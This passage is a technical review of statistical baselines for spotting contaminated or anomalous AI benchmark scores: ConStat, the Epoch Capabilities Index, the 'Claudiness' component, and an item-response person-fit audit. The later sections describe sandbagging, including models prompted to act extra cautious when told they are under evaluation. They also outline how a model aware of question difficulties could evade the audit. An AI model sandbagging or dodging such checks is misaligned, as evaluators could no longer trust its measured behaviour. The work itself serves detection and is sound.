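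No model had a significant excess over rephrased questions. Using synthetic questions for comparison, ConStat flagged four results: Mistral-7B-v0.1 on GSM8K and HellaSwag, Llama 3 70B on ARC, and the chat version of Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag. Meta had already reported contamination of that last model on HellaSwag, a rare case where a developer's own account supports the test. Using different benchmarks for comparison, ConStat flagged five results, all from models it had not flagged using synthetic questions: Phi-2, Phi-3-mini and OLMo 7B on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on ARC and HellaSwag.

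The contrast is clearest on GSM8K. This table also includes models from outside the reference set. Excesses with a p-value below 1% are in bold.

| Model | GSM8K score (%) | Excess over rephrased questions | Excess over synthetic questions | Excess over MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 58.9 | +1.0 | −0.3 | **+36.4** |
| Phi-3-mini | 76.7 | −1.7 | −2.9 | **+16.3** |
| InternLM2-Math 7B | 72.9 | −1.2 | −0.9 | **+39.4** |
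| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 39.0 | −0.9 | **+8.3** | −7.7 |
| Experiment26-7B | 74.5 | +2.1 | **+7.6** | **+29.7** |
| Qwen 1.5 4B chat | 6.5 | +1.6 | **+5.4** | −25.4 |

Dekoninck and colleagues do not think that Phi-2 memorised GSM8K. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers, while their version of MathQA requires it to choose an option immediately. They suspect that Phi-2, a small model trained with a focus on reasoning, can solve some problems only when it writes out its reasoning. Its MathQA score would not reflect this skill, so its expected score on GSM8K would be too low.

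The InternLM2-Math models support this explanation. The base version scored 35.6% on GSM8K, 7.2 points below the score predicted from MathQA. The finished version scored 72.9%, 39.4 points above its predicted score, but showed no excess when the prediction was based on synthetic questions. The gains from later training therefore carried over to new GSM8K-style problems, but much less to MathQA. A more direct test would be to let all the models write out their reasoning on MathQA and see whether the excess disappeared.

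Mistral-7B's excess of 8.25 points is better evidence of contamination than Phi-2's 36.4, because it was measured against synthetic questions in the same format as GSM8K. The next version, v0.2, had a similar excess of 6.6 points. But if MathQA had been the only comparison, Mistral-7B's GSM8K score would have looked slightly lower than expected.

Qwen 1.5 4B's score on GSM8K looks 5.4 points too high compared with synthetic questions and 25.4 points too low compared with MathQA. The smaller 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.2% on GSM8K, so the 4B model's 6.5% probably reflects a problem with answer format. If so, the 5.4-point excess may also come from a difference in how many answers the marking program could read, rather than from leaked questions.

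In May 2024, Experiment26-7B was one of the top three models of its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and the other two had nearly identical results. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that these models may have come top partly through selection, because the leaderboard had thousands of entries and developers often adjusted their models to improve benchmark scores. Luck in a single round of selection would not be enough, since the standard error on GSM8K at a score of 74.5% is about 1.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally able models would therefore gain about 4 points by chance. Repeated adjustment could add more.

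### When synthetic questions suit the suspect

Phi-2 scored no higher on GSM8k than expected from its results on synthetic questions, although it scored 6.3 points lower on the human-written problems of GSM1k than on GSM8k. Chance or a difference in difficulty could explain part of this discrepancy. But the Phi models also did unusually well on synthetic questions. On all four original benchmarks, Phi-3-mini scored between 2.9 and 6.9 points lower than expected from its synthetic results, and Phi-2 was about 5 points lower on three of them.

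Dekoninck and colleagues warn that synthetic questions are probably easier for the model that wrote them. They may also be easier for models trained on similar text, and Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text written by larger language models. GPT-4 Turbo's questions might then raise the Phi models' expected scores and hide some contamination. The difficulty correction can't remove this effect, because it adjusts only for difficulty that all the models share.

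### How large an ordinary excess is

ConStat's p-value measures how strong the evidence is that a model lies above the curve. To judge whether the model lies further from the curve than ordinary models do, an evaluator would also need the spread of the reference models around the curve, which the separate rankings remove from the fit.

A rough estimate from the published results puts the standard deviation of the other reference models' excesses on GSM8K at about 9 points with MathQA as the reference benchmark, but only about 2 with synthetic questions. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 2 points on tests of this size. Phi-2's excess of 36 points with MathQA and Mistral-7B's 8 with synthetic questions are therefore about equally unusual, at nearly four standard deviations each.

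This weakens the case against OLMo 7B, which had a significant excess of 8.9 points over MathQA. The chat version of Llama 2 70B was 10.5 points above its expected score, while Gemma 1.1 7B was 15.8 points below and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 was 13.9 below. Relative performance on MathQA and GSM8K varies so much between models that a 9-point gap is ordinary.

### Contaminated reference models

The reference models supply the expected score, so contamination in them also affects the verdict on other models. After the check, Dekoninck and colleagues removed Mistral-7B-v0.1 from the reference set. To avoid raising the false-positive rate, they kept Llama 3 70B and the chat version of Llama 2 70B, although they thought both were highly likely to be contaminated on several benchmarks.

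The line between removal and retention is thin. These are the excesses over synthetic questions for two of the models:

| Model | ARC | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 2.2 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | removed |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | kept |

Two of Mistral-7B's results were significant after the correction, compared with one of Llama 3 70B's, and Mistral-7B's successor showed the same pattern. These are reasonable grounds for treating the two models differently, but the models' average inflation is almost the same.

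According to Dekoninck and colleagues, contaminated reference models only make the test more conservative, meaning less likely to flag a clean model. The basic argument is sound, because inflating a reference model's score on the original benchmark raises the scores at some ranks and lowers none. The expected score for other models can then only stay the same or rise, so their excess over it can only stay the same or shrink. In the extreme case where leaks had added 8 points to every reference model's score, a suspect that had also gained 8 points would have no excess. Testing the reference models against each other would not reveal the problem either.

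The claim fails when the leak is in the reference benchmark. Suppose clean models that score 50% on MathQA score 40% on GSM8K, and every reference model has gained 10 points on MathQA from leaked answers. The curve then gives an expected GSM8K score of 40% for a model that scores 60% on MathQA. A clean model that earned its 60% will probably do better than 40% on GSM8K, and ConStat may flag it. MathQA, SciQ and LAMBADA are all public, so this could happen. The risk is lower with newly generated questions.

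The smoothing can also break the rule slightly. Very heavy smoothing turns the curve into a straight line, so raising one end lowers the other. If the strongest of five evenly spaced reference models gains 10 points from leaks, the expected score at the weakest model's level falls by 2 points. With twenty models, it falls by less than 1, so the problem is minor in practice.

A raised expected score makes a test for contamination conservative, but it can make a test for sandbagging wrongly flag an honest, clean model that falls short of that score. An evaluator who used ConStat's curve to look for hidden ability would have to be much stricter about which reference models to keep.

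### Tests without reference models, and reasoning models

Some later work omits the correction for difficulty. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to 64% when the questions were paraphrased, and takes this as a sign of strong contamination. The paraphrases may also have been harder or less clear. Running models with no suspected contamination on both versions would show how much of the 18-point drop to attribute to the wording.

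*PaCoST* (2024) compares a model's confidence on original questions with its confidence on similar new ones, and reports suspected contamination in almost every model and benchmark it tests. ConStat found no significant excess in performance on original questions over rephrased ones in any of its 20 reference models. Both results could be correct, because training on a question may make a model more confident without making it more accurate. But if PaCoST's new questions were slightly less natural than the originals, uncontaminated models could also be less confident on them, and a comparison within one model can't rule that out.

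Contamination is harder to detect in models trained to reason at length. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated such models and tested ten detection methods in two scenarios. In one scenario, most methods did little better than guessing, even though the leaked questions had greatly inflated the models' scores. This result does not apply directly to ConStat, which was not tested and relies on scores, while the ten methods look for signs that a model has seen particular questions. But it does make reference models harder to choose, because evaluators have fewer reliable ways to check that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

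*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes ConStat's evidence as statistical rather than causal and lists the need for "a defensible reference" among the method's limitations. That need is hardest to meet for the strongest models. If a model beats every reference model on the reference benchmark, its rank is 100%, and the formula sets its expected score to the best reference model's score. The spline can extend the curve further, but there are no data to check the extension against, so a developer testing the world's strongest model would have to guess at that part of the curve.

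## Claude models compared with a single score of general capability

ConStat predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its score on a single other benchmark, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses every benchmark the model has been tested on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results on 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, which implies an expected score on each benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models have tended to score above this baseline in software engineering and below it in maths and vision.

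### From other benchmarks to an expected score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

This is the same item response curve, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

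Most models have taken only a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that took different tests. In this invented example, all three benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 50% | not tested |
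| B | not tested | 73% | 27% |

If we set the medium benchmark's difficulty to 0, Model A's capability is also 0, because A scored 50% on it. A scored 88% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is −2, because $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. Model B scored 73% on the medium benchmark, so its capability is 1, and it scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model A never took the hard benchmark, but its capability is 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty, so it should score about 12%.

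Real scores don't agree this neatly, so Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that gave the smallest total squared error across all the scores. The scale is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The published index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The current version of the index also estimates how uncertain each number is. Epoch AI illustrates the expected scores with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) but different slopes:

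| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a model with an ECI of 145 does as well on WeirdML and ARC-AGI as a model with an ECI of 150 is expected to. Its residual is 10 points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI, although it is ahead by 5 ECI points on both. Benchmarks also differ in how noisy they are, and the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's standard deviation is 10 points where the expected score is 50%, it is 6 points where the expected score is 90%.

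The index uses no information about training compute, release date or developer, which makes it convenient for closed models such as Claude. But it has two weaknesses as a baseline. First, the suspect score is one of the inputs used to calculate the model's expected score. Models in the paper's data had about seven scores each, so if all seven counted equally, an unusually high result on one benchmark would raise the capability estimate by about a seventh of the excess, and the residual would be a seventh too small. Second, as with ConStat, inflation shared by all models would go unnoticed, because the benchmark would just appear easier.

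### The largest residuals

The single number predicts benchmark scores fairly well. It accounts for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The mean squared error is 0.0098, or a typical miss of about 10 points, so a gap of that size is ordinary.

Ho and colleagues single out two benchmarks where the predictions fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models scored higher than expected and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on image tasks.

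That reading is sensible because models from the same developer differed from their predicted scores in the same direction, and the direction changed with the subject. But leaked SWE-bench problems could also have raised Claude's scores on that benchmark. Specialisation and contamination are hard to tell apart here because both raise a model's scores in one area without changing the others. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI. Its scores in its own field will then look too high even if it has never seen a test question.

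Ho and colleagues looked for a general effect of training for benchmarks. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers report and once from benchmarks that those developers don't report. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, or about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37). The comparison averages over all developers, so it could miss a larger effect at one company.

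### A component that separates Claude from other models

Principal component analysis finds the few numbers per model that best reproduce a table of scores. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. The second varies most among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to the data behind the index in four steps:

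1. Keep benchmarks created in 2023 or later, and models with at least eight scores.
2. Merge the different reasoning settings of each model, taking its best score on each benchmark.
3. Convert the scores to the logit scale, and fill each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.
4. Calculate the components.

The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly even, so it amounts to general capability. The second gave large weights to these benchmarks:

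| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard maths | −0.26 |
| VPCT | predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | questions about videos | −0.35 |

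The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Its main positive weights are on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. SWE-bench Verified does not have a large weight, so the component does not mainly reflect the coding gap that Ho and colleagues had found.

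The third step may exaggerate the pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably often other Claude models, so a filled-in Claude score will tend to be close to their scores. That would make Claude models look more alike than they do in actual test results.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how adding a second component can change whether a result looks suspicious. The benchmark has a weight of 0.19 on the first component and −0.26 on the second. As an invented example with standardised scores, suppose a Claude model scores 3 on both components and 0.2 standard deviations below average on this benchmark.

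| Baseline | Expected score (standard deviations from average) | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | $0.19 \times 3 = 0.57$ | −0.77 |
| General capability and Claudiness | $0.57 - 0.26 \times 3 = -0.21$ | +0.01 |

With one dimension, the model looks suspiciously weak at maths. With two, its maths score is what one would expect from a Claude model.

### Whether Claudiness explains the maths scores

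Adding a component can only shrink the total squared residual in the data used to fit it. With as many components as benchmarks, no residuals would remain. The improvement in the table above is therefore not evidence that Claudiness is more than a name for the anomaly.

One test compares each component with the components of random data of the same shape. By this test, Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant. Results differ when the same test is applied to other collections of scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both kept one factor, which accounted for 79% of the variance in the first paper and 75% in the second. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found up to three factors.

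Predicting scores that were left out of the fit is a harder test, because a component that only describes noise will make those predictions worse. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) ran this test on 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and two components predicted best. The second component separated coding and long documents from competition maths and agentic web search, and it ranked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet above the much newer GPT-5.5. This is good evidence for a second dimension that sets Claude apart from OpenAI's models, although the two analyses don't place all agentic tasks on the same side.

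A component can pass this test and still reflect something other than ability, such as the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 combinations of models and harnesses on 54 benchmarks. When the data included harnesses built for particular models as well as a common one, the second component accounted for 10.1% of the variance and reflected the harness. Some of the scores behind the ECI also come from outside sources that used different set-ups for different models. Part of Claude's lead on agentic tasks could therefore come from its harness.

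Even if the difference in ability is real, its cause remains unknown. If every Claude model had deliberately underperformed at maths, the analysis would find much the same component, and no Claude model would have an unusual residual. Adjusting for whatever a developer's models have in common also removes any misconduct they share.

Evidence for an innocent explanation of Claude's weakness in maths has to come from outside the scores. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and concludes that the company seems to be shaping Claude this way on purpose. If so, the weakness should shrink once Anthropic works more on maths.

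Claude's shortfall in maths seems to have shrunk. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version of the index that keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its maths benchmarks alone. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is as good at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the maths and general ECIs were within 1 point of each other for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whereas the gap was larger for earlier models. Claude's advantage in software engineering remained.

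These gaps also depend on a choice of baseline. The maths scale, like the general one, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither can show a gap. Epoch AI's own analysis puts these two models at opposite ends of Claudiness. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weaker at maths than its general capability would suggest, the rescaling hides that weakness and changes every other model's gap. Epoch AI warns against using the figures for long-term trends in a subject, but they can still show a change within one model family.

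The two-component baseline fitted to older Claude models predicts weak maths for any model that is strong at agentic tasks. Opus 4.7 could therefore look suspiciously good at maths merely because it no longer has that weakness.

An uneven profile should also seem more or less strange depending on why general capability dominates the data. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate but rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. An isolated weakness would need a special explanation in the deep world, but in the contingent world it could just mean that a company had spent its money elsewhere. The first component would be large in both worlds, so its size doesn't distinguish them. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world.

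### How the dates of the models change the correlations

Benchmarks agree more closely when the models span more years. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but cautions that the figure depends on which models were tested. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI can complete, includes results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

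The effect can be large. Suppose scores on two tests both rise by 10 points a year, and models released at the same time vary around that trend by 5 points on each test, with the variation on one test unrelated to the variation on the other. The correlation between the tests is then 0.89 across models released evenly over five years, but 0.25 across models released within a single year.

The index explains a large share of the variation partly because a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 on nearly everything. Its typical error of 10 points is small compared with that difference, but it may be larger than the gap between two leading models released in the same month. An evaluator who wants to know whether one of those two is unusual needs the spread of residuals among recent models.

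The number of dimensions may also change over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed four benchmarks and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer connects the fall with the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. But the samples had only eight and four models, respectively. With four models, there are at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.

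### Adjusting for compute, size and family

The ECI leaves out how a model was made. Several other methods include it, and they change which models stand out.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* reduces the scores of about 100 public models to a few capabilities and relates these to training compute within each family:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log F_m + \nu_f$$

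Here $S_m$ is the model's capabilities, $F_m$ is its training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into capability. A logistic curve then converts the capabilities into an expected score on another task. Each model's capabilities are compared with its own family's line, so an inefficient family no longer looks like a series of underperforming models. The method also precisely predicted GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks from simpler tests. That makes a separate agentic dimension unlikely among the models of the time, although Epoch AI's newer data suggest one.

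*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* objects that this approach needs a separate coefficient for every pair of family and benchmark, and reports that it fits and predicts poorly. The framework instead gives each family one starting level for each skill, and assumes that size and data help all families equally:

$$\theta_i = \alpha_l + \beta^{\top} x_i, \qquad \text{expected score} = \gamma_j + (1-\gamma_j)\,\sigma\big(\lambda_j^{\top}\theta_i + b_j\big)$$

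- $\theta_i$ is model $i$'s ability on each skill.
- $\alpha_l$ is the starting level of its family $l$.
- $x_i$ is the model's size and amount of training data, and $\beta$ is their effect.
- $\lambda_j$ is how much benchmark $j$ depends on each skill, and $b_j$ sets how easy it is.
- $\gamma_j$ is the score from guessing.

A weakness in maths that all Claude models shared would be included in the maths part of $\alpha_l$, so a Claude model would have a low maths residual only if it did worse than other Claude models after adjusting for size and data. The framework also assumes that families' starting levels cluster around a common average. If a family has only one model, its estimated starting level stays closer to that average, so a new developer's first model is partly judged against other developers' models.

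Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many supposed capabilities are measures of model size. When an analysis leaves size out, its dominant factor largely tracks the number of parameters. Principal components also wrongly treat measurement error as part of capability. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. On tests from BIG-Bench Hard, this model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unseen tests better than observational scaling laws did.

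Suppose two models score 70% on every benchmark, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion. They have the same capability on the ECI, and neither has an unusual residual. If the baseline also accounts for size, the smaller model scores much higher than expected, and an evaluator might ask how its developer achieved that.

All three methods need the size or training compute of each model, so they are hard to apply to closed models such as Claude.

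### Separate factors for each benchmark

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways abilities might be organised, using answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It measures how badly each structure fits the correlations between answers and how well each structure predicts held-out answers. The prediction score is the chance that a right answer receives a higher predicted value than a wrong one.

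| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Related benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor and unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor and related benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

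The most flexible structure, in the last row, fit the data best, but its predictions were among the worst. Evaluators who judged it by fit alone would have adopted a baseline that was fitted to chance patterns in the data.

Hardy and colleagues preferred the general factor with unrelated benchmark factors, known as a bifactor model. Model $i$'s tendency to answer question $j$ of benchmark $k$ correctly is

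$$\lambda^{(g)}_{kj}\, g_i + \lambda^{(f)}_{kj}\, f_{ik} + \epsilon_{ikj},$$

where $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $f_{ik}$ is whatever else helps it on that benchmark, the $\lambda$s are weights, and $\epsilon_{ikj}$ is noise. If a model does too well on one benchmark, $f_{ik}$ will be high. Leaked questions, practice and a real skill could all raise it. But the excess stays visible as a separate number for that model and benchmark, whereas Claudiness spreads it over a profile that then counts as normal.

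They also estimated that contributor information accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than architecture or type of tuning. This category combines who submitted the model, how well they documented it, and unrecorded differences in training. The result supports using a model's origin as a covariate, but it doesn't show which of these differences the adjustment removes.

Size was a much better guide to general ability than to raw scores. Hardy and colleagues rated the reliability of its effect as

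$$\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \text{variance of the effect between groups}},$$

where $\beta$ is the average effect. It was 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. Suppose a tenfold increase in size adds 10 points on average. A reliability of 0.53 means that the gain has a standard deviation of about 9 points from one group to another, so the average gain is a poor basis for an expected score. At 0.97, the standard deviation is less than a fifth of the average effect.

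### Four abilities instead of one

A 2026 extension of the ECI replaces its single measure of capability with four, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. It also includes human test-takers. People find many visual puzzles easy and expert science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of questions by difficulty fits both groups. The version with four measures predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one.

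The data alone were not enough to identify the four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on one set only after the analysis included the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

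The assumption about families affects whether low scores look like sandbagging. If a new model has only a few scores and they are low, the assumption pulls its estimated ability up towards the family's trend, and the low scores stand out as negative residuals. If it had many low scores, the data would outweigh the assumption, and the model would appear less able.

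## Answers to safety questions compared with those of 171 other models

Two models can get the same total on a test by passing very different questions. Most of the baselines so far give a model one expected score per benchmark, so they would not distinguish the two. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* instead compares the pattern of a model's answers with the pattern predicted from other models' results. The researchers, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether this would expose models that change their behaviour during a safety evaluation.

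### Easy questions failed and hard questions passed

The technique comes from educational testing, where it is called person-fit. A test-taker who fails easy questions and passes hard ones has produced an improbable pattern, even if the total is normal. The usual measure of this is $l_z$, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes as

$$l_z = \frac{\sum_i (X_i - P_i)\,w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\,w_i^2}}, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}.$$

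Here $X_i$ is 1 if the test-taker passes question $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_i$ is the IRT estimate of the chance that someone of that ability passes it. The weight $w_i$ is positive for questions the test-taker will probably pass and negative for those they will probably fail, so expected results add to the sum and unexpected ones subtract from it. The denominator is the standard deviation of the sum, so a large negative $l_z$ means the pattern of results is improbable.

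Suppose a model has chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 on four questions. The last two columns show what each answer adds to the sum.

| Chance of passing | Weight | Passes only the two easy questions | Passes only the two hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | +0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | +0.28 | −1.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | +0.25 | −0.59 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | +0.22 | −1.98 |
| Sum | | +0.97 | −5.66 |
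| $l_z$ (sum divided by 1.15) | | +0.84 | −4.91 |

Both patterns total two, close to the expected 2.1, but the first has a probability of 45% and the second 0.06%.

### Sandbagging by acting safer than usual

The audit used 196 questions from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A model passes by refusing, so "ability" here means how strictly it refuses. Easy questions are requests that nearly every model refuses, and hard ones are requests that most models carry out.

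To imitate sandbagging, the researchers gave models a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling them that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Unlike in ordinary sandbagging, the models scored higher than they normally would, because they hid their willingness to help with harmful requests by acting safer.

The prompts came in three versions: a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive. The extra caution also had three scopes:

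- **Uniform:** the model is more cautious on every question.
- **Targeted:** it is more cautious only in the category of harm where it is weakest.
- **Triggered:** it is more cautious only when a particular phrase appears.

The researchers call the targeted and triggered scopes selective. They flagged any run with an $l_z$ of −0.87 or below, which was the 10th percentile among 171 genuine models that had received no such prompt, so the threshold also flags about 17 of those models. The test used no earlier results from the model under suspicion.

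| Scope | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Selective caution is easy to detect because the model starts refusing hard requests in one area while still answering easier ones in others. There were few runs, though. Even if all 31 targeted runs were independent, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be about 75% to 97%, and they probably weren't, since the same models seem likely to appear under several prompts. The number of questions mattered less. With 100 questions instead of 196, person-fit flagged all 11 targeted runs under the plain prompt and one of the 11 uniform runs.

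Uniform caution mostly goes undetected because it makes a model's answers look like those of a model that is always stricter. It raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units. In the four-question example, an increase of that size raises the chances of refusal to 0.98, 0.96, 0.70 and 0.38, so the model will most likely refuse the first three requests and carry out the last. At the higher ability, that pattern has an $l_z$ of about +0.7, which is ordinary.

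It is unclear why the incentive prompt made uniform caution so much easier to detect. The prompt may have made the models unevenly cautious, but with ten runs the difference could also be partly due to luck.

### The model's own earlier ability

An auditor who already has an ability estimate for the model can detect a change in strictness. The researchers estimated ability again from 40 questions and flagged the model if the estimate had changed by more than the smallest difference a 40-question test can detect. This caught 84% of the uniform runs.

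This method is much less useful against selective caution, which raised ability by only 0.24 to 0.35 units. On a question of sharpness 1, an increase of 1.69 raises a model's refusal rate from 50% to 84%, while an increase of 0.3 raises it only to 57%. Forty such questions would measure ability with a standard error of about 0.32, so the smaller change could not be reliably distinguished from measurement error.

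Together, the two tests detected 94–97% of runs in every scope. Only one or two uniform runs went undetected, and these must have come from the incentive prompt, because the ability check detected every plain and persona run that person-fit had missed.

Using both checks raises more false alarms. If the ability check wrongly flagged 10% of genuine models, as person-fit does, and the errors were independent, the two together would wrongly flag 19%.

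Neither test would detect a model that has acted cautiously in every evaluation since its release. Its earlier and current ability estimates would both be 1.69 units too high, so the difference between them would be zero. Its pattern of answers would match that of an ordinary strict model. To detect this, an auditor would need an earlier estimate from a time when the model had no reason to think anyone was testing it.

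A change in ability can also have an innocent cause. Companies that host models sometimes change the software or compress the model without changing its name. A third test, added for such cases, compares a hosted model's individual answers with its earlier ones. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too close in ability for a 40-question test to tell apart on any benchmark, yet these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 answers.

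This test needs a baseline too, because a hosted model doesn't reproduce its own answers exactly. On Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, the median disagreement between repeated runs was 2.8%. On TruthfulQA, where a small change in wording can change how an answer is marked, it was 25%. One hosted model's TruthfulQA answers differed from those it gave two months before on 33.6% of questions. The researchers concluded that its behaviour had changed, because their resampling estimate of ordinary disagreement was only 2.0%. Compared with the median model's 25%, 33.6% would look much less remarkable.

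The researchers acknowledge that they tested only models acting on a prompt, and that a scheming model that varied its answers more cleverly might be harder to catch. They also did not test a model trained to evade the audit. Such a model could use a simple strategy, because the method relies on public estimates of each question's difficulty. If the model knew those estimates, it could add refusals in order of difficulty to look like a stricter model, just as it could imitate a weaker model on a test of ability.

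### Who belongs to the cohort

If $l_z$ followed a standard bell curve, 10% of ordinary models would fall below −1.28, whereas the audit's threshold is −0.87. Sinharay helps to explain the difference. IRT estimates a model's ability from the same answers that $l_z$ then judges, and the estimate absorbs some of the chance variation. On a long test, the variance of $l_z$ is therefore not 1 but about

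$$1 - \frac{\left(\sum_i P_i'\,w_i\right)^2}{I\,\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\,w_i^2},$$

where $P_i'$ is how fast the chance of passing rises with ability, and $I$ is the test's information about ability (the larger it is, the more precise the estimate).

The mix of questions determines how much the variance shrinks. If all the questions are equally sharp, and a model refuses half of the requests 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, the standard deviation of $l_z$ falls to about 0.67, which puts the 10th percentile at −0.85. On a long test with the same mix as the four-question example, the standard deviation hardly falls. A fixed threshold of −0.87 would wrongly flag about 10% of ordinary models in the first case and 19% in the second. One threshold for all 171 models is therefore stricter on some than on others, and the corrected version of $l_z$ that Sinharay derives would be fairer.

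The mismatch with the bell curve is an old problem. In *Methodology Review*, Meijer and Sijtsma conclude that sound person-fit methods exist for the Rasch model, the simplest form of IRT, in which every question separates stronger from weaker test-takers equally well. For other forms, they find that most person-fit statistics depart from their theoretical distributions on tests of short or moderate length. The audit uses one of these other forms, so it was sensible to take the threshold from real models, although the threshold then depends on which models are included.

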